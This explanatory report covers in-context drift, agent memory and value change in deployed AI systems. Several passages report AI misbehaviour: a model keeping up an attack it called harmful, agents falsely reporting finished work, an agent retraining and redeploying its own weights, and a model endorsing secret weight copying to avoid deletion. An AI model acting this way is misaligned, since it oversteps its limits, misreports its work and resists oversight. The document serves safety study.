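Järviniemi and colleagues varied the number of clarifications in the summary of the model's earlier work from 0 to 16, in steps of two, and ran each version 25 times. From about four clarifications on, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the clarifications did not change its conduct. It still attacked in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, so the true rate there is at least about 89%, with 95% confidence. Only the explicit instruction not to attack made a large difference. With that instruction, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere between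 about 3% and 31%.

A simple mistake about the facts therefore doesn't explain the behavior well. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to go on with the task. They collected 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the answer that the maintainer was simulated. For example, in 12% of its answers Mythos 5 treated a 2026 date as a sign of an artificial environment, although it had been in service only since June 2026.

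The replays also let the researchers check rival explanations. New evidence that the model came across as it worked is an unlikely cause. When the researchers interrupted the runs after each turn to ask about the maintainer, Mythos 5 did answer "simulated" more and more often as the attack went on. But another model reviewed the tool outputs and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and evidence for a link in only one. Mythos 5 probably wasn't reacting to the replay itself being fake either, since it considered this possibility in only 9% of runs. Poor reasoning ability is also an unlikely cause, since less capable Anthropic models gave fewer invalid arguments.

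The same method also works with the situation fixed and the weights changed. The researchers gave the scenario to ten models, 225 times each. Across all of them, 42% of runs continued the attack in some form, so the problem was not limited to one checkpoint. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued it, perhaps partly because it more often suspected an alignment test.

These reconstructions differed from the original run. A simulator without internet access supplied the tool results, and the researchers had replaced misleading words in the original summary, such as "personas" for the real people. Even the version with no clarifications was therefore more accurate than what the model had read in July. The gap between what the models said and what they did also depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person,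 the gap nearly disappeared for three of the other models but remained for Mythos 5.

Replays can show which inputs change a model's behavior, but not how the model came to respond to them that way. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks, even when it used convenient but false reasoning to do so. To test that, they would need details of the model's training, which only Anthropic has.

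## How behavior changes during a long session when the weights do not

In the replays of the July attack, Mythos 5's answers about the maintainer shifted as a run went on. Its weights stayed the same throughout, and only the text in its context window changed.

A model can pick up a rule or pattern from that text and apply it immediately, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, the coding assistant's user has told it to begin certain function names with "fetch". The software splits the conversation into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which the model passes through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer adds information from earlier tokens to each list, and a feedforward network then transforms each list separately. By the end of the stack, the last token's list reflects the user's correction, so the model scores "fetch" higher than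 "get" as the start of the next name.

### Outputs become inputs

Let $c_t$ be the context at turn $t$, $y_t$ the model's output and $o_t$ whatever comes back, such as a user's reply or the result of a command. Then

$$y_t \sim p_w(\,\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = (c_t,\, y_t,\, o_t)$$

The weights $w$ have no time index because they never change. The context grows at every turn, and part of it is the model's own output.

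This complicates the failure rate $r(w, D)$ from the section on testing, where $D$ was the mix of inputs. In a long session, the model helps produce $D$. Testers can sample opening requests from real use, but the context at turn 50 doesn't exist until the model has taken 49 turns, and two runs that start from the same request can produce very different contexts.

In a made-up example, suppose a coding assistant submits a change without running the code 2% of the time, as long as it has always run the code so far. Once it has skipped this step in a session, it skips it 30% of the time. A test of opening requests will find a rate of 2%. At the fiftieth change, the rate is

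$$0.02 \times 0.98^{49} + 0.30 \times (1 - 0.98^{49}) \approx 0.20$$

or ten times as high. Both probabilities are fixed properties of the model. By the fiftieth change, the assistant has usually reached a context in which the higher one applies.

### Context as a temporary weight update

Context can have the same effect on an output as an edit to the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked out what that edit would be. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output for the current token without the context, $a_C$ its output with the context, and $W$ the first weight matrix of the feedforward network. The smallest edit that can replace the context is

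$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying the edited matrix by $a$ gives $Wa + W(a_C - a) = Wa_C$, which is what the network would have received with the context in place. For example, if each quantity is a single number, with $W = 2$, $a = 3$ and $a_C = 4$, the result is 8 with the context and 6 without it. Raising $W$ to 2⅔ gives 8 without the context.

Dherin and colleagues checked a fuller version of the formula on a 10-layer model they had trained on linear regression, which means fitting a straight-line rule to data. The two calculations agreed to within about 0.000001. They also fine-tuned a model on the examples instead of putting them in its context. Its errors fell in much the same way, and the weight changes from fine-tuning pointed in similar directions to the calculated ones.

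The edit depends on the current token. If the next token has $a = 1$ and $a_C = 4$, then $W$ has to rise to 8 instead of 2⅔, so no single edit can exactly replace a conversation. The computer never makes the edit, which is only a mathematical equivalent of what it does, so the checkpoint doesn't change. Dherin and colleagues found one fixed edit that approximates a whole context, but only for a single-layer model on the same regression tasks. Their theorem is good evidence that freezing the weights doesn't by itself keep behavior close to what testers saw. Experiments are needed to measure how much a real conversation changes a real model's behavior.

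### How much context it takes

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how a model's behavior shifts as examples accumulate in the context. They chose five personas that language models seldom adopt unprompted, including a psychopathic one, a narcissistic one and one that thinks life has no meaning. For each persona, they took 1,000 statements and asked the model, yes or no, whether it would say them. Before each question, they put up to 128 other questions in the context, each with the answer the persona would give. They then measured the probability that the model would answer the new question as the persona would. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, and repeated the experiment on two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

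They fitted a formula to the results. If $p$ is the probability of an in-character answer after $N$ examples, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m$$

Here $b$ is the model's starting point, which is negative for a persona it tends to reject, $\gamma$ is the strength of the examples, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly further examples lose force. The last term (in which $a$ is now just a fitted constant) covers steering, a technique in which researchers push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction with strength $m$. In an ordinary conversation $m$ is zero, and the model becomes more likely than not to answer in character after

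$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

examples. With invented values of $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the tipping point is 16 examples. The model answers in character 2% of the time with no examples, 12% with 4, 50% with 16 and 88% with 36. A tester who stopped at four examples would see a small effect and might well expect it to stay small.

On held-out data, the formula's predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual ones across the five personas, and its predicted tipping points had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones. But the held-out data came from the same personas and models at other steering strengths, so predicting a tipping point for a new trait requires measuring that trait first. The formula also describes averages better than individual cases, and every example in the context pushed the same way, which rarely happens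 in a real conversation.

### Opinions and persona

More natural conversations also change models' answers. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them a task and then asked the question again. For some models, the task was ten rounds of debate with another model, or of that model's attempts to persuade them, about moral dilemmas and risky requests. Others read political texts or researched political topics on the web, and nobody tried to change their answers. The table shows the percentage of stated answers that changed.

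| | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| **DeepSeek V3.1** | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

Grok 4 shifted most after reading, at 27.2%. The readings ranged from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. Longer conservative texts generally led to larger shifts. With progressive texts, any shift usually came early.

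Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its choices in 40.0% of cases but its stated answers in only 24.9%. Under persuasion, stated answers shifted within the first few rounds, while actions kept shifting as the conversation went on. Asking a model for its opinion is therefore an unreliable way to check whether a long session has changed its behavior.

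The first two columns of the table can't be compared directly with the last two, because the questions differed. Chance may also explain some of the shifts on close questions. A model that changes its answer after a good argument isn't necessarily misbehaving. Still, a tester who recorded only GPT-5's first answers would have had a poor idea of what it would say after ten rounds of debate.

A model's general character can change too. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that earlier researchers saw significant drift within eight rounds when Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model, talked to itself. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures this kind of drift inside the model. The researchers compared a model's average internal activations in its usual role as a helpful assistant with its activations when it played other characters, such as a hermit or a ghost. The difference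 gave them an axis on which they could place any reply.

Other models then played users in conversations with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each conversation ran for up to 15 turns, and there were 100 for each kind of topic. The three models stayed close to their usual role when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about AI self-awareness.

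Drift may depend less on the length of a session than the word suggests. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. If position depends mainly on the latest message, a practical request might bring the model back to its usual role without a new session. But users write each message in response to the conversation so far, so the effects of topic and history are hard to separate.

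### Goals and long tasks

An agent can also drift from its goal during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents run a simulated stock portfolio over more than 100,000 tokens. The standing instructions set one goal, such as maximizing profit, while the agents received emails and news articles promoting another, such as cutting emissions. The researchers scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). When the instructions merely stated the profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. When instructed to ignore emissions completely, they drifted much less, and the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns already in the context.

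In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation for 30 steps and found essentially no drift in newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after its 30 steps, with the record of its drift in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The versions of Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably kept to the goal.

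In a related test, the problem was worse when the temporary goal lasted longer. GPT-4o-mini pursued that goal for 16 or 32 steps, failed to switch back properly, and handed over to the model being tested ten steps later. After the 32-step version, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. The other models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

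More direct tests would not have identified the vulnerable models. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at following its standing instructions when a user contradicted them, yet it drifted in several of the longer simulations. The setting also mattered. When the agents sorted patients in a simulated emergency room, most recovered from GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, perhaps because the task was simpler. Menon and colleagues ran each test only 5 or 10 times, and companies have since released stronger models, so the ranking is less informative than the general finding that a model can resist pressure for a whole session and still follow a bad record that someone else has left in its context.

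During a long session, a model can become less capable as well as less likely to stick to its goal. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe "context rot", in which accuracy falls as the context gets very long. Menon and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation of a vending-machine business in which even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically over runs of more than 20 million tokens. Long contexts can also weaken a model's refusals.

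### Agents change what they see next

The unsold stocks were in the portfolio as well as in the conversation, so deleting the conversation wouldn't have sold them. An agent's actions change the files, accounts and programs it will use later, so $o_t$ in the formula above depends on everything the agent has done. The agent also often chooses its next input by deciding which file to open.

Errors can persist through an agent's false reports. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that could run commands on a computer. Some agents took destructive actions that affected the whole system, and in several cases agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. Another agent that relied on such a report would start from a false premise, even if its own context contained no errors.

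Improvements also persist. The agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) edited its own program, the code that calls the language model and gives it tools. Its score on a sample of real software problems rose from 17% to 53% without any training of the model. A developer who had tested the agent only before these edits would have badly underestimated its later ability, and comparing hashes of the weights would not have detected the improvement.

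### The agent that retrained its own model

In some systems, an agent's environment includes its own weights. In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which describes its experiment with two copies of a model with public weights. One copy ran a coding agent, and the other ran an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded from the same checkpoint.

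The application translated plain English into "kelp", a query language that Irregular had invented. At first it got 0% of the test queries right. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction didn't mention training, weights or deployment, but the agent had access to the application's code, evaluation and training tools, the weights and the means to deploy a new model.

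The agent concluded that the shared model was causing the problem. It fine-tuned the model and replaced the old version, which changed both the application and every later copy of the agent.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or files suggested it, though they were less reliable at carrying out the whole update.

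Retraining was a reasonable way to teach a model a language it had never seen, and the experiment gives little reason to think that the agent wanted to change itself. But Irregular also showed that such retraining can have effects nobody asked for. In one demonstration, the new model absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the source. In another, the model stopped refusing something it had earlier been trained to refuse. Each change reached every service and agent that used the shared model, including those unrelated to kelp.

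Whether a model stays frozen therefore depends on which people and software agents can write to its weights. Customers who reach a model over the internet normally can't overwrite the company's checkpoint, and neither can their agents. But an organization that runs a model on its own computers has the weights as a file, and any agent with the right permissions can replace it. Taking away the training tools may not prevent changes to the weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that language models can also edit their weights themselves.

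Irregular points out that training a model and deploying one can each be legitimate work, but doing both makes a lasting change that nobody separately approved. It recommends controlling whether an agent may modify the model at all, and how people evaluate and approve the result. Routinely comparing hashes would reveal that the model had been replaced, but only after the new one was in use.

### Starting a new session

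Users can undo much of this drift by opening a new session. If the weights are frozen and the system has stored nothing elsewhere, the new session starts from the state the developer tested. The ten rounds of debate that shifted GPT-5's behavior would not carry over. A developer can also limit sessions to the length its tests covered, which doesn't require detecting drift.

Starting a new session is also a more reliable remedy than giving new instructions in the old one. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the standing instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, in line with their earlier actions.

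But restarting a session doesn't make the model less likely to drift. If testers examined five turns and users typically take fifty, each new session can still go beyond the tested range. On long tasks, an agent restarted with an empty context also doesn't know what it has already done, so the software usually gives the new session a summary or a log. Menon and colleagues' takeover tests show what can happen when that record contains drift. The agent may have written the problem into the summary itself. Popular AI (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* that some OpenAI models did this during training, and that at least one of their unauthorized instructions changed later behavior. Memory that survives the session can also carry these problems forward.

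Clearing the context does not undo the agent's effects on its surroundings, such as deleted files and false reports. In Irregular's system, it doesn't restore the original model either, because every new session loads the retrained weights. Someone would have to notice that the agent had replaced the old checkpoint and then put it back.

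## How memory features carry learning from one session to the next

Memory features put saved text into the context of later sessions, so starting a new session no longer clears that text. This spares people from explaining their job again in every new chat and lets agents build on earlier work.

### How a detail gets from one session to another

A memory system selects what to keep, writes it down, stores it, retrieves it later, and sometimes merges or deletes entries. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives an example of a memory system going wrong. A user tells ChatGPT, "I'm in Singapore and need a dinner recommendation for tonight." After the trip, the user asks for takeout that is still open, and ChatGPT lists all-night restaurants in Singapore.

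Choosing what to save is partly guesswork, because there is no way to know in advance which remarks will matter later. ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, relied on strong cues such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July" and didn't save most of what came without one. Newer systems save details without an explicit request, so they miss less, but they can also store a passing remark as a lasting fact. If a system doesn't save a detail, the original conversation is usually the only record of it.

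The model then writes the detail as a short text, and may drop the date or the reason. For example, it might save "The user is in Singapore" when the user is there for only a week. Mistakes like this are easier to trace if the system records where each entry came from. On Anthropic's platform for agents, every change to an entry creates a separate version that nobody can edit. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that each version an agent writes links to the session that produced it. A developer can then look up what was said in that session.

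A stored entry can go out of date even if no one changes it. Several agents may also try to change the same entry at once. To avoid overwriting another agent's work, a program can send Anthropic's system a hash of the text it read, and the system makes the change only if the stored text still matches the hash. An Anthropic store holds up to 10,000 entries. Once full, it keeps its old entries and rejects new ones.

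At the retrieval step, the software can put all of a small memory into the context, but it has to search a large one. According to brewpirate's *Memory Overview*, an unofficial description of Claude Code, the software scans at most 200 memory files, newest first, and a model picks five results, so it can easily leave out a relevant note. The records of this step vary in quality. Anthropic's platform logs each file an agent opens. ChatGPT may list "Sources" under an answer, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the list may not show everything that shaped the answer. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says Gemini sometimes displays a similar label by mistake.

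Merging and deleting keep the memory current. ChatGPT is now supposed to change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* summarizes OpenAI's own tests, in which accuracy over time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. Recall of facts reached 82.8%, and following the user's preferences reached 71.3%. ChatGPT therefore still fails to stay current about a quarter of the time in tests designed to check this. Ordinary users probably see stale answers less often, since most questions don't depend on a fact that has expired.

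### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remember

The three big chat assistants all build a profile of the user and can add to it without asking first. They differ in how much of the profile the user can see.

In June 2026, OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's list of saved memories with a profile that a background process keeps rewriting based on many conversations. Users can read and correct a summary of the profile, but the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT still uses. Users can return to the older list where OpenAI offers that option.

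Anthropic's Claude used to condense a user's chats into a summary every 24 hours. It now writes short files on separate topics during the conversation, and Anthropic promises in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that users can read, edit or delete every file. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, uses the same files, so a remark in a chat can change what the agent does the next day. By default, Claude doesn't save information about sensitive subjects such as health or religion, and it never saves information about some others, such as criminal history.

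Google began extending Gemini's memory of past chats to free users outside Europe in February 2026 (9to5Google, 2026). According to *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026), it was hard to keep track of what Gemini remembered until Google introduced a Memory summary in November. The summary is officially for adult subscribers in the United States, but *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it worked on a free account abroad.

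| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the user can read** | A summary that may omit details | Every topic file | A summary sorted by category, with a history of changes |
| **How to remove a detail** | Delete it from the memory, and from every chat, file and connected app that contains it | Delete or edit the topic file; deleting the chat leaves the file in place | Delete it from the summary; if it came from a connected app, delete the chats that contain it too |
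| **How to ask without memory** | Open a temporary chat and choose "Unpersonalized" | Switch memory off before the first message | Switch off the use of past chats in the settings |

Removing a detail from ChatGPT takes several steps because it can be stored in both a saved memory and the chat it came from. The memory can remain after a user deletes the chat, and ChatGPT can still draw on the chat after the user deletes the memory. The "Don't mention this again" button makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up but doesn't delete the source. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

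A company whose employees use Claude can see less of what Claude remembers than the employees can. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that the owner of a business account can't view or edit a member's memories in the product, and that the audit log doesn't record members' own edits. Data exports do include the entries, so an investigator could find out what an employee's memory contains now, but might not be able to tell what it contained when Claude gave a strange answer. If the owner switches memory off for the whole organization, the entries remain, but members can't see or delete them until the owner turns it back on.

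### Instruction files, skills and shared stores

Coding agents also read instruction files that people keep alongside a project's code, such as the CLAUDE.md file that held the "fetch" rule. MinIO's *How memory works* lists several equivalents, including AGENTS.md and .cursorrules, and notes that people can edit them with git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. A team that uses git can require a colleague to approve each new line before any agent reads it, and can restore an earlier version of the file with one command. This approval step, which no chat profile offers, only works if agents can't change the file without going through the same review.

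A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, such as preparing a quarterly report. The agent usually sees only a short description of each skill and opens the folder when a task seems to match. If the description is vague, the agent may overlook a useful skill or open it for the wrong task. Some skills also contain scripts for the agent to run, so a reviewer has to check code as well as written instructions.

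Shared stores let many agents learn from each other's sessions. Netflix uses Anthropic's version to carry over corrections that its staff would otherwise add to prompts and skills by hand, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. A developer can attach up to eight stores to a session, and each is writable unless the developer makes it read-only. Company-wide rules might go in a read-only store, and each customer's preferences in a writable one. The file system enforces the restriction, so an agent can't write to a read-only store whatever its instructions.

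If an agent saves something wrong, the developer can fetch an earlier version of the entry and write it back, but no single command does this for a whole store. Old versions may disappear after 30 days, although the system always keeps the recent versions of an entry that still exists. Suppose an agent saves a bad note in April, acts on it and then deletes it, and the company discovers the damage in June. The text of the note may be gone unless someone exported the history. Developers can also wipe the text of an old version, for example if it contains a leaked password. The system still records who made the change and when, but an investigator can no longer read the text the agent read.

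### Dreaming

Agents write their notes one at a time, and after many sessions a memory store fills up with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced a feature called dreaming that cleans up these entries (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*, 2026). Unlike the command that condenses a long conversation, dreaming can draw on the sessions of many agents at once. In November it was still a research preview.

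A dream is a job that a model runs in the background. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes how it works:

1. The developer chooses a model, an existing memory store and between 1 and 100 transcripts of past sessions. They can add general guidance, such as "ignore one-off debugging notes".
2. The model reads the store and the transcripts. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it finds across sessions.
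3. It writes the result to a new store and leaves the old one unchanged. This takes from a few minutes to a few hours.
4. The developer reads the new store and either attaches it to future sessions or throws it away.

Developers can watch what the model reads and writes during the job and read the transcript afterward. They can't use the guidance to change a particular sentence, but they can edit the new store by hand. They can also undo a dream by going back to the old store, which is a better safeguard than most memory systems have.

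Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says developers can review the changes before they take effect or let dreaming update memory automatically. A dream now produces a separate store, so an automatic update presumably means the developer's software switches agents to the new store before anyone has read it.

Reviewing the new store also takes effort, because the dream may have rearranged all of it. A line-by-line comparison with the old store then shows changes everywhere, most of them harmless, and a reviewer could easily miss one that matters. The latest value of an entry might be a temporary exception that the dream has turned into a rule. Dreaming also looks for "workflows that agents converge on", which can be bad habits. If ten agents have each learned to skip a slow safety check, a dream could record skipping it as the normal procedure and pass that on to an eleventh.

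"Dreaming" is also OpenAI's name for the process that rewrites ChatGPT's profiles. Users can correct the summary once the new profile is in use, but they don't get a draft to accept or reject beforehand.

### What people can limit and undo

Memory does better than weight updates on most of the five properties from the background section, but less well than one might expect of something stored as plain text.

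People don't always control how long a memory entry lasts, since ChatGPT's background process can change one without the user noticing. An entry in a shared memory store can affect every agent in a company.

Limiting the amount of text in memory doesn't bound an agent's behavior, but making memory read-only comes closer. If the weights are frozen and every memory store is read-only, nothing an agent learns in one session can reach the next through its memory, although it can still leave files and other changes behind. Read-only access also keeps out text that outsiders try to plant through the agent, but it means giving up learning through memory.

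A note's effect depends partly on when the software retrieves it and what else is in the context at the time, so nobody can fully predict that effect from the note's text. Deleting a bad note does not delete other notes that an agent has based on it. On Anthropic's platform, a developer could trace those notes, because the logs show which sessions opened the bad note and what they wrote afterward.

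Memory also has an advantage in testing, because testers can leave it out. They can run the same task many times with the memory store attached and many times without it. The weights are identical, so any difference larger than chance comes from the memory. Developers can simply not attach a store, and chat users can try the settings in the table. In ChatGPT, however, OpenAI may use limited context about the user's safety even in an unpersonalized chat. This happens in rare, high-risk situations, which safety testers are likely to care about.

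A test without memory shows how a system performs on a new user's first day, which can differ greatly from how it performs for most long-term users. Harvey, a legal AI company, told Anthropic that in its tests, agents completed tasks about six times as often with dreaming. An evaluation with an empty memory store could therefore badly understate what such an agent can do and miss what it has learned from its notes about how to behave.

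### Two harmless notes

Suppose the programming team gives its coding agent a shared store. One developer finds that the made-up customer records in the team's tests don't reveal certain bugs, and the agent saves a note:

> Run tests on a copy of last night's customer database.

A week later, another developer asks the agent to keep some outside contractors informed. "The logs only contain made-up records," the developer explains, "so just post them." The agent saves the instruction without the reason:

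> When a test fails, post the full log in the channel we share with contractors.

With only the database note, real customer records appear in the logs, but the logs stay inside the company. With only the log note, the contractors see made-up records. With both, the next failed test sends real customer records to contractors outside the company. Neither developer did anything wrong, and both notes accurately record what the team wanted.

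Let $f(M)$ be the probability that the agent leaks customer records while fixing a failed test, when the notes in its context are $M$. With invented numbers,

$$f(\varnothing) = f(\{\text{database}\}) = f(\{\text{log}\}) = 0, \qquad f(\{\text{database},\ \text{log}\}) = 0.9$$

The last figure is below 1 because a capable model may notice the problem and ask about it. A reviewer who approves notes one at a time and considers only what each would do by itself gets zero for both, and adding the separate effects also gives zero. Testing the agent before release couldn't have revealed the leak either, because neither note existed yet.

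The reviewer could check every new note against all the old ones, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. A store with $n$ notes contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 19,900 for 200 notes and about 50 million for a full Anthropic store. Some problems involve three notes, and 200 notes form 1.3 million groups of three.

Retrieval makes most of these combinations irrelevant, since notes that never appear in the same context can't combine. But it doesn't help with this pair, because the software picks notes that fit the task and both notes are about tests. If it picked 5 of the 200 notes at random for each task, it would pick both about once in 2,000 tasks. When a test fails, it would probably retrieve both. On most tasks the pair would never come up, so a trial run on a broad sample of the agent's work might not reveal the problem.

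Testing the store as a whole is more promising, by giving the agent all its notes and simulating the tasks they concern. A dream might help by merging the two notes into one entry about failed tests, where a reviewer would be more likely to notice the conflict. It might also make matters worse by shortening "a copy of last night's customer database" to "a copy of the database". The team could also block customer records from leaving the company, regardless of what the notes contain.

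After a leak, investigators can find the cause fairly easily by removing one note at a time from the full store and replaying the failed test. Removing either the database note or the log note stops the leak, so both are identified as causes, though neither caused a leak when tested alone. But if another agent has saved the log instruction in different words, removing one copy doesn't stop the leak, and investigators may wrongly rule it out as a cause.

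## Whether persistent memory can change a system's goals

The two notes about test logs caused a leak without changing the agent's goals, which were still to fix tests and keep the contractors informed. An agent might also save something that changes its goals, even though its weights stay frozen.

### New beliefs and old values

In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd (2025) imagines an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest toward people. While reasoning about a task, it concludes that certain animals or AI systems are people too, and it saves that conclusion. Its training still leads it to avoid harming people, but it now applies this to many more beings. Herd compares it to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian.

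A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 100 to not harming a person and a weight of 10 to the benefit its company would get from deleting an old AI system. If $p$ is the probability the agent assigns to the old system being a person, the agent deletes it when $100p < 10$, or $p < 0.1$. At $p = 0.01$, the agent goes ahead. If a saved note later raises $p$ to 0.5, the agent refuses, although both weights are unchanged.

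The argument has four premises:

1. Agents will have lasting memory that they write to themselves.
2. Some of what they save will affect how they interpret their values, such as a view about who counts as a person or what counts as harm.
3. They will act on those beliefs in later sessions.
4. Developers can't easily block such beliefs without also blocking useful learning.

When Herd wrote, he knew of no agent with the self-directed memory he had in mind. Agents now routinely write their own notes, but there is much less evidence about how often they save beliefs that bear on their values. Herd mentions reports of ChatGPT conversations, possibly influenced by the memory feature, in which a persona called Nova claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, but he hadn't studied these reports closely or reproduced them.

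Herd expects that most of what agents learn won't change their goals. A note about which folder a report belongs in is harmless. But "this customer's complaints are usually unfounded" is a useful fact that also changes how an agent treats the customer, so such notes would be hard to filter.

Whether models act on a new belief is easier to test. In *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, Juggins (2026) invented a 2027 report in which a prestigious research group concluded that 11 advanced language models were moral persons. Juggins fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 6,903 made-up documents about the report, which put the belief in the model's weights. Juggins also gave the original model a summary of the report in its context, which is closer to what a memory store does.

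Both versions then answered 50 questions about an AI that had taken money from its user's bitcoin wallet and complained that its work was degrading and unpaid. The original model almost never sided with the AI. The fine-tuned model did so in 38% of its answers, and the model with the summary in its context did so more often.

Juggins tested only the fine-tuned model in longer conversations. When the subject was AI welfare, it called itself a moral person, although the invented report didn't cover it, and approved of secretly copying its weights to another server to avoid deletion. In five other scenarios it behaved much like the original model, even when it had the chance to make unauthorized payments to an AI that complained about its work. There were only five runs per scenario, but the new belief seems to have had a large effect in conversations about AI welfare and little effect in others.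 Juggins suspects that the model needed a cue, such as the year 2027, to apply the belief. Similarly, a note in a large memory store has no effect until the software retrieves it.

### Value systematization

In Herd's example the values stay the same, but an agent could also save a conclusion about its values. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes how an agent can come to treat several of its values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Someone who starts with ordinary moral intuitions comes to care mainly about maximizing welfare, and then keeps promises or tells the truth mostly because that tends to make people better off.

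Suppose the programming team's coding assistant follows the team's rules, protects customers' data and finishes its tasks. Then the rule that a colleague must review every change holds up an urgent security fix. The assistant reasons that the rules exist to protect customers, releases the fix without a review, and saves the note "Our rules are there to protect customers." In most sessions the note doesn't change the assistant's behavior, because following the rules protects customers. The assistant acts differently only when it thinks breaking a rule would protect them better, so a test that never creates such a case won't reveal the change.

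Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, meaning keeping the values one already has. Utilitarianism is simple but has implications that most people reject, so it appeals mainly to those who care a lot about simplicity. An AI system that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might combine them into a desire for power. One that valued obedience and human morality might combine them into doing what people would want under ideal conditions, which Ngo counts as a helpful case.

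He also gives reasons to expect less of this in AI systems than in people. Neural networks have fewer limits on size and data than brains do, so they have less need to simplify, and developers may deliberately make models' values hard to change. Even people do it selectively, looking for principles behind their moral views but seldom behind their taste in food.

Ngo was writing mainly about training. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (Subramani, Arike and colleagues, 2026), a series of posts that Herd co-wrote, extends the idea to memory. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, points out that until recently, anything a model concluded about its goals disappeared when the chat ended. An agent with memory can save the conclusion, and if agents share a memory store, one agent's reflection can affect all of them.

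The post lists several things that could lead an agent to reflect on its goals. Its values may conflict, as in the example of the security fix, or it may face a situation in which nobody's preferences are clear. Its understanding of the world may also change. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, came to believe that personal identity is only psychological continuity, and concluded that it makes little sense to care a lot about one's own future and not at all about other people's. Developers may also encourage reflection. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character the company wants the model to have, and in it the company says it hopes Claude will endorse its own values after careful thought.

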